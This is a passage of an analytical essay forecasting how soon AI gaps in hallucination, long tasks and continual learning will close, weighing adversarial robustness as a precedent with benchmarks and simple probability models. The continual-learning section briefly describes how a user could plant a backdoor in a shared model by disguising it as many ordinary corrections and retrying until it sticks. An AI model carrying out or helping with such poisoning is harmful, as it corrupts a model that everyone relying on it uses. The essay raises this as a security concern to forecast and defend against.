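Continual learning already works in some narrow settings. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict when Bosch's machines will need maintenance. Bosch had introduced 25 product configurations over five years, and its machines produced too much sensor data to keep. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives in the study. But predicting maintenance is a single task with a clear measure of success, whereas Patel's video editors have to learn many different things from vague feedback.

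Catastrophic forgetting has remained a problem for language models in practice, although early work gave some reason to think they might be less prone to it than small networks. French describes work from 1993 in which forgetting disappeared when researchers first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain. New examples then resembled what the network had already learned. Language is also fairly regular, and pretraining covers a huge sample of it.

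### Updating a language model after release

Much of the research in 2026 concerns on-policy self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher. Suppose a model has spent a day drafting contracts for a law firm, and the firm's corrections are still in its context, the text it can read while working. The model with the corrections is the teacher, and the same model without them is the student. The student drafts a new contract, and at each word the developers compare the probabilities that the teacher and student give to the possible next words. If the teacher gives the firm's preferred phrase a 90% probability and the student gives it 20%, training raises the student's probability. After enough training, the student should use the phrase without seeing the corrections.

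The method needs no automatic check on the finished contract, and the student learns from its own drafts, so its weights should change little. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) cites a demonstration by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues that a model can learn new skills this way while keeping its old ones. But the paper found the training signal "powerful yet fragile", and argues that the method doesn't automatically protect old skills as well as reinforcement learning does. In October, *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) favoured a rival approach that combines the weights of different versions of a model.

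Other researchers have tried to make learning a regular part of how a model is used. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes a system that extracts general lessons from an agent's past work, trains them into its weights, and runs the updated agent to gather more experience. This is much closer to learning on the job than a single extra round of training is. Nobody has yet shown that such a loop can run for months in an ordinary workplace and keep improving the agent.

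Limited experience is a further obstacle. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel points to Cursor Tab, a model that suggests edits to programmers and learns from the ones they accept. It handles over 400 million requests a day, all for the same skill. A single employer's preferences might appear in only a few dozen corrections. A person could learn from so few, but models trained with current methods mostly can't.

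### Patel's argument and the replies

Patel argued in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that this gap would delay the economic effects of AI. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make many small improvements. He compared instructing a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written advice to the next beginner, who could not play Charlie Parker from notes alone, however good they were.

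He estimated that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that the lack of this ability was a major obstacle.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also noted that AI companies were paying suppliers to build training exercises for particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be largely pointless if they were about to have a system that could learn such skills at work. However, a company might pay for the exercises while also developing such a system, since it has products to sell in the meantime.

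Some critics reply that models don't need to update their weights. *When Memories Get Good* proposes combining long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation. This could count as continual learning if the system improved over time, because the definition doesn't require new weights. The reply is strongest for jobs done entirely in text. An employee who reads and writes 10,000 words a day produces, in roughly six months (125 working days), a record of about 1.7 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Claude Opus 5 can read 1 million tokens at once.

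Video is much harder to fit. By Patel's figures, an hour takes about a million tokens, so an editor who watches four hours of footage a day would need 500 million in six months. Llama 3 70B, an older open model, uses 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, so 500 million tokens would take 160 terabytes. Newer designs need less memory. Summaries can shorten the record, but they may leave out what the editor learned. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes undid a hard-won improvement because its summary omitted the reason for it.

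Others expect frequent retraining to be enough. In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay, an *AI 2027* writer gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028. In the *AI 2027* scenario, developers add a round of training every week and later every day, using more and more data from real work, until AI researchers find something better. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought ordinary fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning could probably handle Patel's podcast tasks, but that no company offered it as an easy-to-use feature. He also thought models differ from people in degree, since they learn less from each example and are worse at judging their own work but are improving at both.

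Greenblatt's diagnosis is plausible, and it means forecasters should watch how well models learn from small amounts of data. Frequent retraining can keep a model's general knowledge up to date, but it helps an individual employer only if the model can learn from the small amount of data that employer has.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 provides the best evidence that models can learn quickly within a session. The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark, introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of simple video games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public and kept only the games that at least two people could complete. It says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean every person can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*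 describes one game that only 6 of 12 people completed.

In spring 2026, the best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored only 0.43% and 0.18% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. They often saw what a single action did but drew the wrong conclusion about the rules. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% that summer, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

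Astra worked out unfamiliar rules in fewer attempts than people needed, a kind of efficiency that ARC Prize had expected to remain a human advantage. This is strong evidence against the idea that language models can't learn anything new without changing their weights.

Astra's scores also depended on what it retained from its earlier moves. In one set-up, it kept only the written notes it saved. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning, and OpenAI's software condensed the conversation when it grew long. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone and 98.6% with the fuller memory. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Patel therefore seems right that written notes lose something important, but Astra recovered it without any change to its weights.

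The ARC-AGI-3 games don't test whether learning lasts. The human participants attempted about nine games in 90 minutes. A system could master every game in one session and retain none of that experience the next day. The rules of a game also never changed, whereas in most jobs, colleagues, customers and projects change over months, so some early lessons become outdated.

OpenAI has tried to make its models' memory last longer. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a feature of the company's Codex programming tool that lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of its work after its context fills up. Astra also scored 96.3% on a test of finding particular passages in contexts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor. These are improvements in recall, which is only part of continual learning.

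### Nobody agrees on a measure

Several research groups have tried to test learning over a series of related jobs. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared each system's score when it could use earlier experience with its score when it started every problem afresh. Their normalised gain is

$$\hat{g}=\frac{\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

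where the $\bar r$ terms are the average scores with and without experience, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. A system that scores 40 without experience and 55 with it, out of 100, has a gain of 25%. It has achieved a quarter of the improvement open to it.

In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels. It should need fewer searches as it learns what the labels mean. Halfway through, the database changes, so the agent also has to discard what is no longer true. Systems often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback contradicted them.

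The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained an average of 25.4% across the tasks. Replacing the full history with a notepad reduced this to 18.2%, and reduced GPT-5.4's gain from 20.1% to 7.8%. One specialised memory system matched GPT-5.4 with its full history, but none clearly beat it. All these models came before GPT-6 Astra. Asawa and colleagues did not test methods that update the weights, and each task contained only tens of problems.

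*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses tasks that are closer to office work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of levels and finished 23.3% of tasks when it could revise each failed submission once.

These scores are hard to interpret as a measure of learning. An agent that learned nothing but had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 46% of all levels and finish 24% of the tasks, which is very close to the actual result. The tested agent may still have learned something if the later levels were harder, but the headline scores can't show whether it did.

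There are many other candidates. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compares agents that do 100 tasks in sequence with agents that do each one separately. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests learning across machine-learning research projects and lists at least five more benchmarks, on subjects ranging from software repair to news forecasting. Robustness researchers, by contrast, had a single score that almost everyone accepted. A forecaster who predicts only that "continual learning will be solved" could find one benchmark that supports the claim and another that contradicts it.

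A better test would give an AI system and a newly hired person the same job for six months. Judges who didn't know who had done which work would compare samples from the first and last weeks. The gap would count as closed if the system ended up at least as good as the person, had improved by at least as much, and could still do everything it could do at the start. The test would be expensive. Developers might also replace the model before the test ended, so the testers would have to decide in advance whether the new model could be given what the old one had learned.

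### Will the gap close in a jump?

A hallucination rate can fall from 40% to 20% and then to 10%, and each step helps forecast the next. Progress may be less visible when researchers still lack a method that works. They can learn a great deal from ten failed methods without producing anything for users, and the eleventh may work. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to almost 100% in about four months, even faster than the jump on FrontierMath's Tier 4. ARC Prize noticed a similar pattern within the games, where models generally played about as efficiently as people once they understood the rules.

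But a working method might still need years of improvement. In his December 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel compared continual learning to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 made that ability famous in 2020, and developers were still improving it years later. Patel expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but wrote that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

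These two patterns can both hold. A breakthrough could take systems from almost no lasting improvement to some, and developers would then have to reduce forgetting, mistaken lessons and the number of examples needed. Forecasters should therefore make separate estimates of when a system will first keep improving for months and when one will learn as well as a person. A flat trend before the first milestone is weak evidence of how long the second will take.

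### The seven features

The table applies the seven features to two ways of learning. The first column of verdicts covers a system that learns only from one trusted employer. The second covers a shared model in which a company combines lessons from all its users.

| Feature | One trusted employer | Lessons from all users |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case target | Absent for most jobs | Present for security |
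| Adapting opponent | Absent | Present |
| Unreliable measurement | Present | Present |
| Weak return to scale | Absent within a session, uncertain over months | Uncertain |
| Cost to ordinary performance | Present when weights change, mild for notes | Present |
| Unclear standard of success | Present | Present |
| Weak commercial demand | Absent now | Absent now |

An employer wants a system that makes better decisions on average, so each useful lesson helps. A shared model has to meet a stricter standard, because a single malicious lesson could affect everyone who uses it. Patel asks how a company would stop users from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular signal. Someone could disguise it as thousands of ordinary corrections, check whether the next version had absorbed it, and try again if it hadn't. The backdoor would last until somebody found and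 removed it, whereas attacks on today's models usually end with the session.

Tests of continual learning are unreliable, partly because a capable model can score well without learning and partly because the most relevant results take months to collect. Researchers also disagree about whether notes count as learning and how long an improvement must last. In this respect, continual learning is in a worse position than robustness research, which had bad tests but a clear goal.

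The evidence on whether scale improves continual learning is mixed. Newer models are far better at learning within a session. But in Asawa and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%. No published trend shows whether more computing power produces improvement that lasts for months.

Changing a model's weights puts its old skills at risk, much as adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. A developer can limit the damage by testing each update and restoring the previous version if an important skill gets worse. Storing new information in notes instead avoids this risk, although a wrong note can mislead an agent for as long as it stays in memory.

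Demand for continual learning was weak for much of the problem's history but is now strong. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the start-up Engram describe their plan to train a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. Large developers have an even stronger incentive to solve the problem, because a customer who switched to a competitor would lose a system with months of experience and have to train a new one.

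## How much weight should a forecaster give this precedent?

A forecaster should count adversarial robustness as one case among several when nobody is attacking the system, and give it much more weight when somebody is. This weighting matters because the chance of a gap closing within three years might be 14% if progress is about as slow as it has been on robustness, but 83% if it resembles progress on letter counting.

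### One gap, many reference classes

The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be correct, yet they lead to opposite advice for John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects everyone who uses probabilities, not only those who define probability as frequency. On this view, a probability always depends on how one describes the case.

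Hallucination also fits several reference classes, and each suggests a different forecast. It is a widely cited fault of language models, and the chart in Gubailovsky's article shows about 60% of such faults still noticeable two years after publication. It is also a broad problem that companies badly want to solve, like driverless cars, which took 13 years to get from DARPA's mock town to a public service in part of Phoenix. And it is a weakness that some experts call fundamental, like adversarial examples, which are still unsolved after 13 years.

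Choosing a narrower class helps only up to a point. Venn's doctor would ideally look up consumptive Englishmen who had already moved to Madeira. The equivalent class for hallucination would be broad weaknesses of language models that companies want to fix and that involve no attacker. That class has only a handful of members, most of them unsolved, so it offers hardly any outcomes to learn from. An insurer with a million policies can test which way of grouping customers best predicts their deaths, but three gaps are too few for a forecaster to run such a test.

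The essay *Multitudinous outside views*, by a forecaster with a strong record in tournaments, observes that a dozen AI researchers would suggest at least a dozen reference classes. It recommends using several, because "hedgehogs know one reference class, but foxes consult many hedgehogs". This is good advice, but the average still depends on which classes the forecaster chooses. Someone who lists five discouraging classes and one encouraging one will get a discouraging average.

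### A base rate or an analogy?

There is a strong case for starting from past outcomes. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision-makers tend to see each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that their forecasts are too optimistic because they start from plans and scenarios. *From Nobel Prize to project management* recounts that in 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to check their forecasts against the results of comparable projects. The textbook chapter *The outside view* cites a 2012 study by Lovallo and co-authors in which the outside view, which bases forecasts on similar past cases, did better for private-equity investments.

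But in all these examples, the forecaster had many past cases that closely resembled the new one, as one school textbook resembles another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has proposed a test: if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and has no base rate. Adversarial robustness fails this test as a guide to the three gaps. A classifier that mistakes a cat for guacamole, after a computer has searched for a way to fool it, has little in common with an assistant that never learns an editor's taste. Adversarial robustness is also a single case, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate how often such problems get solved.

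People also tend to choose an analogy after they have chosen the answer. A pessimist mentions robustness, an optimist replies with competition mathematics, and neither learns anything. Forecasters call this reference class tennis. The glossary entry *Inside outside view* notes that the meaning of "outside view" may have expanded. People now use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to expert opinion and being suspicious of strange predictions, although the experiments that gave the outside view its good reputation tested none of these.

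An analogy can still be useful if it explains why something happened. Adversarial robustness is worth studying because researchers have a fairly good idea of why it has stayed unsolved and can check whether the same causes apply to other problems.

### Who has argued from robustness?

Several researchers have used the record of adversarial robustness as a warning. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini calls it a cautionary tale for researchers who study whether AI systems behave as intended. Rando and colleagues draw a similar lesson for people trying to secure language models. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI infers that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average performance.

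All three apply the precedent to problems that involve an attacker or a worst case. FAR.AI's version counts against applying it more widely, since worst-case performance can lag behind average performance only if the average improves faster. Ordinary hallucination and undisturbed long tasks are mostly problems of average performance. None of these researchers extends the precedent to them, and an inference that does so is only as strong as the comparison of features that supports it.

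Few people know the history of adversarial robustness better than Carlini, but he is very uncertain about AI progress in general and doesn't conclude that it will be slow. Willison's link post *19th March 2025* quotes him as saying he would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years. He would also not be surprised if they improved only in "normal" ways.

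### The seven features side by side

The table compares image robustness with the three gaps. The columns for the gaps cover ordinary use, and the last column covers any of the three when someone is trying to make the system fail.

| Feature | Image robustness | Hallucination | Long tasks | Continual learning | Any gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case target | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
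| Adapting opponent | Only in testing | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unreliable measurement | Yes, especially before 2020 | Mainly for long texts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak return to scale | Yes | For caution, not for knowledge | Not for checkable work | Unknown over months | Probably |
| Cost to ordinary performance | Yes | Yes, but reducible | Mild | Yes, if weights change | Yes |
| Unclear standard of success | No | For long texts | For matters of judgement | Yes | Often |
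| Weak commercial demand | Yes | Mostly no | No | Not any more | Mostly no |

The features did not contribute equally to the delay in image classification, so counting them in each column would be misleading. Continual learning, for example, has poor measurement and an unclear standard of success. Poor measurement was at most a contributing cause of the delay in image classification, which had a clear standard. Both features may well slow continual learning, but the robustness precedent provides little evidence about how much.

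The first row is the most informative. A worst-case target was the most likely cause of the delay in robustness, and the three gaps mostly have no such target in ordinary use. They acquire one, along with a real opponent, when somebody publishes false pages, plants instructions or feeds malicious lessons to a shared model. A forecaster should therefore treat each gap under attack as a separate problem, to which the record on robustness applies almost directly.

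### A model with two kinds of gap

Suppose that every gap is either slow or fast. The closing rate is the chance per year that a gap still open will close, and it is $a$ for slow gaps and $b$ for fast ones. If a forecaster thinks there is a probability $w$ that a particular gap is slow, the chance that it will still be open after $T$ years is

$$P(\text{open after } T)=w\,e^{-aT}+(1-w)\,e^{-bT}$$

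Here $e$ is the constant 2.718…, and $e^{-aT}$ is the share of slow gaps that would remain open after $T$ years. The rate applies only to gaps that are still open, and their number keeps falling, so with a rate of 0.6, about 45% of gaps close in the first year instead of 60%.

A forecaster can work out a rate from the share of past gaps that survived. If a share $S$ is still open after $T$ years, the rate is

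$$r=-\frac{\ln S}{T}$$

If 60% of language-model faults are still noticeable after two years, they disappear at a rate of 0.51/2, or about 0.26 a year. At that rate, a fault has a 54% chance of disappearing within three years. But a single rate fits the list poorly because some faults vanished within weeks while others lasted for years, which is why there are two rates.

The same formula can't give a closing rate for robustness, because robustness is a single gap that is still open, and one gap doesn't provide a surviving share. The formula can only show how well different rates fit. A gap with a closing rate of 0.05 a year has a 52% chance of staying open for 13 years, while one with a rate of 0.26 has less than a 4% chance. The slower rate fits better, but about two in fifty gaps with the faster rate would also stay open that long by chance.

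#### An illustrative example

Let $w$ be 0.3, $a$ be 0.05 and $b$ be 0.6. These values are illustrative, and no dataset determines them. The chance that the gap closes within three years is

$$1-(0.3\times 0.861+0.7\times 0.165)\approx 63\%$$

Four years later, the gap is still open. If 1,000 gaps started out as 300 slow ones and 700 fast ones, about 246 of the slow ones and 64 of the fast ones would remain open after four years, so a gap that is still open has a 79% chance of being slow. Over the next three years, about 34 of the remaining slow gaps and 53 of the fast ones would close. That is 87 out of 310, so the passage of time alone has lowered the chance of closing within three years from 63% to 28%.

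Now suppose a new measurement shows rapid progress, and that half of the remaining fast gaps would show such progress but only a tenth of the slow ones. That leaves about 32 fast gaps and 25 slow ones, so the probability that this gap is slow falls to 44%. The chance that it closes within three years rises again, to 53%.

The general rule uses odds, the probability that the gap is slow divided by the probability that it is fast. If the evidence is $R$ times likelier for a fast gap, the forecaster divides the odds by $R$:

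$$\frac{w_{\text{new}}}{1-w_{\text{new}}}=\frac{1}{R}\cdot\frac{w}{1-w}$$

In the example, odds of 3.87 divided by 5 give 0.77, which is the same 44%.

### Which inputs matter most?

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the chance that the gap closes within the following three years.

| Change to the example | At the outset | After four years open | After evidence of rapid progress |
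|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 28% | 53% |
| w = 0.1 | 77% | 49% | 72% |
| w = 0.5 | 49% | 21% | 39% |
| a = 0.02 | 60% | 20% | 47% |
| a = 0.10 | 66% | 40% | 61% |
| b = 0.3 | 46% | 35% | 51% |
| b = 1.0 | 71% | 18% | 31% |
| Evidence 2 times likelier for a fast gap | 63% | 28% | 38% |
| Evidence 10 times likelier for a fast gap | 63% | 28% | 64% |

Over these ranges, the starting probability $w$ matters most at every stage. Once there is new evidence, its strength matters second most. The slow rate hardly matters at first, because few slow gaps close within three years whichever value it takes. It matters more after four years, when most of the gaps still open are slow.

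Raising the fast rate $b$ from 0.3 to 1.0 makes early closure more likely, but it lowers the chance of closure for a gap still open after four years from 35% to 18%. If fast gaps usually close within a year or so, one that is still open after four is almost certainly slow. Forecasters who believe that AI problems are normally solved quickly should therefore be more pessimistic than others about a problem that has stayed unsolved for years.

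Robustness affects the calculation mainly through $w$. Suppose a forecaster has collected ten past gaps, two of them slow, and adds robustness as a third slow case. The slow share rises from 2 in 10 to 3 in 11 (20% to 27%), and the three-year chance at the outset falls from 70% to 65%. If the forecaster instead treats robustness as the only relevant case, $w$ becomes 1 and the chance falls to 14%. Most of the disagreement over the precedent is about which of these calculations to do. For gaps in ordinary use, the first is much easier to defend, and even that may give robustness too much weight, because its main cause of delay is missing there.

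The other cases should count for less in forecasts of the attacked versions. Letter counting is very weak evidence of whether developers can stop a determined fraudster. The relevant cases are image classifiers, KataGo and planted instructions, none of which developers have made secure. A forecaster might then reasonably set $w$ at 0.8, which gives a three-year chance of 28% before any allowance for the years already spent.

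Gubailovsky's chart, in which 60% of gaps remain open after two years, offers a rough check on the example. With rates of 0.05 and 0.6, a $w$ of 0.3 would leave only 48% open. Matching the chart requires a $w$ of about 0.5, which lowers the initial estimate of the chance of closure within three years to 49%. Other combinations of $w$ and the two rates would match equally well, since one figure can't determine all three parameters. The chart also describes narrow faults and uses a looser standard than closure, so the right $w$ for a broad gap could be higher still.

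The choice of start date can matter more than anything in the table. Hallucination became a widely known problem when ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so four years is a natural choice. Counting from 1989, when researchers described catastrophic forgetting, gives odds of about 300 million to one in favor of continual learning being a slow gap, far more certainty than such a simple model can justify. Counting from two years ago, roughly when companies began to rely on agents, gives a probability of only 56%. Forecasters should count only the years in which people with enough money and computing power were seriously trying to solve the problem, and they will disagree about when those years began.

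### What the model leaves out

The model treats each gap as either open or closed. With a threshold of 5% wrong answers, it would have recorded no change when Google's models went from answering 41% of AA-Omniscience questions wrongly to 7.5%. Queen and Zou classed 34% of their findings as weakened, and the model would count these as open. Forecasters can partly fix this by setting several thresholds and making a separate forecast for each. For hallucination, they might forecast when an AI model will answer at least 65% of the questions correctly with at most 20% wrong, then 10%, then 5%. The easier thresholds would also provide early evidence about the harder ones.

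Standards can change before a forecast resolves. Suppose there is a 53% chance that a gap will close as measured by today's test, and an independent 25% chance that critics will by then have adopted a harder test that the systems fail. The chance that nearly everyone agrees the gap has closed is then only about 40%. Fixing a threshold in advance makes it clear how the forecast should resolve, but people can still disagree about whether the threshold was a good one.

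The three gaps are also connected. An agent that recognises when it doesn't know something will hallucinate less and catch more of its own errors on long tasks. If each gap has a 53% chance of closing within three years, and the three are independent, all of them close 15% of the time and none of them 10% of the time. If they are instead either all slow or all fast, with the same 44% chance of being slow, all three close 33% of the time and none closes 28% of the time. Each gap still has a 53% chance of closing, so for anyone planning for several gaps at once, multiplying the separate probabilities would understate the chance that all of them close and the chance that none does.

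A constant closing rate does not account for growth in research effort. If the effort on a slow gap doubles every year and the closing rate rises in proportion, the chance of closing it within three years rises from 14% to 40%. Patel expects AI systems to do much of the research themselves soon, which is a reason to expect a rise of this kind or a steeper one. But the rate may not rise in proportion to effort. Thousands of papers on adversarial examples did not produce thousands of times the progress of the first few. If the rate grows only with the square root of effort, the chance is 23%. More research helps most when researchers have a quick, reliable test to separate good ideas from bad ones, and continual learning has no such test yet.

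A forecasting model with a constant closing rate already allows for jumps, since a gap can close suddenly after years without visible progress, as happened on the hardest FrontierMath problems. The model does not account for a discovery that changes many gaps at once. If somebody finds a way for AI models to learn reliably from a few dozen corrections, forecasters should discard the old rate for continual learning and probably revise the rates for the other two gaps.

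### Why a trend usually outweighs the precedent

A trend measures the gap itself, so it can outweigh a precedent, which only suggests what kind of gap this one is likely to be. Adding robustness to a list of ten cases multiplied the odds of a slow gap by 1.5. Evidence of rapid progress that is five times as likely for a fast gap as for a slow one would divide those odds by 5, more than cancelling the precedent's effect.

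The number 5 still needs a justification, and robustness helps justify it by showing that a slow problem can look fast. Between 2017 and 2020, record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to nearly 66%. Carlini says in his talk that he was optimistic when he first saw the chart, and that a line through those early gains would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk. The record is still below 75%. A forecaster in 2020 could have extrapolated from three years of solid measurements and been badly wrong. Since gaps that close slowly can also produce encouraging trends, it would be rash to assume that such a trend is fifty times likelier for a gap that closes quickly.

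A forecaster should trust a long trend more than a short one, particularly when the forecast extends it a long way. The score should measure the same thing as the threshold, because an improving average is weak evidence about the worst case. The trend should also hold when outsiders repeat the test. It should not come entirely from giving up something else that users value, as when a model makes fewer errors only because it answers fewer questions.

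By these criteria, long tasks have the best trend of the three. The 50% horizon has doubled every few months since 2023, and the trend held up when an outside analyst checked it, although it mostly covers work that a computer can score. For such work, forecasters should give the robustness precedent very little weight. The evidence on hallucination is encouraging but more recent. The sharp fall in wrong answers happened at one company over ten months, and some of its competitors' models still guess readily. A ratio of 5 seems about as high as this evidence can support.

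Continual learning over months has no trend to extrapolate, so a forecast has to rely more on precedents. The long history of continual learning itself is a closer precedent than adversarial robustness. The forecast should still give substantial probability to both an early breakthrough and another decade of work.

A forecaster should give the precedent more weight than the trend when someone is attacking the system and the only trend available is an average, such as the share of planted instructions that work. A trend in the effort needed for a successful attack would be much better evidence. If that effort grew tenfold every year against attackers who were free to change their methods, these gaps would start to look different from image robustness, even when someone is attacking the system.

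### Evidence to watch for

Forecasters should decide in advance what would change their minds. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, says people struggle to remember what they thought impossible a few years ago, and which problems they expected to be trivial but are still unsolved. Forgetting the first leads people to underrate progress, while forgetting the second leads them to overrate it. A dated forecast with a threshold and a probability protects against both errors.

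The table lists observations that should raise or lower the chance of early closure. The last row applies to all three gaps.

| Gap | Closure looks nearer if | Closure looks further off if |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Several developers' models give fewer wrong answers and more right ones at the same time | Wrong answers fall only as fast as models decline more questions |
| Long tasks | Success at 80% and 99% reliability improves as fast as at 50%, on work that people have judged | Gains stay confined to work that a computer can check |
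| Continual learning | An agent's lead over a fresh copy of itself keeps growing for six months | The lead stops growing after a few days, or old skills decline |
| Any gap under attack | A successful attack gets steadily more expensive, even with new methods | Failures return within months of each fix |
| All three | Outsiders with a motive to find fault confirm the gains | Each tenfold increase in computing power removes a smaller share of the remaining failures |

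No single one of these observations should fully convince a forecaster that a gap will close fast. The forecaster should first estimate how often the same observation would occur if the gap were closing slowly. Suppose an agent's lead over a fresh copy of itself grew for six months in 60% of fast cases and 15% of slow ones. Observing that growth would then divide the odds of a slow gap by 4. If the figures were 60% and 40%, the odds would fall by only a third.

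A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose two reports each describe rapid progress, and the forecaster treats each as five times more likely under a fast gap than a slow one. If the reports are independent, together they lower the probability of a slow gap from 79% to 13%. If the second only repeats the first company's results on the same benchmark, the probability should stay at 44%, where the first report left it. Similarly, a forecaster who has already lowered $w$ because hallucination involves no attacker shouldn't lower it again when another article makes the same point.
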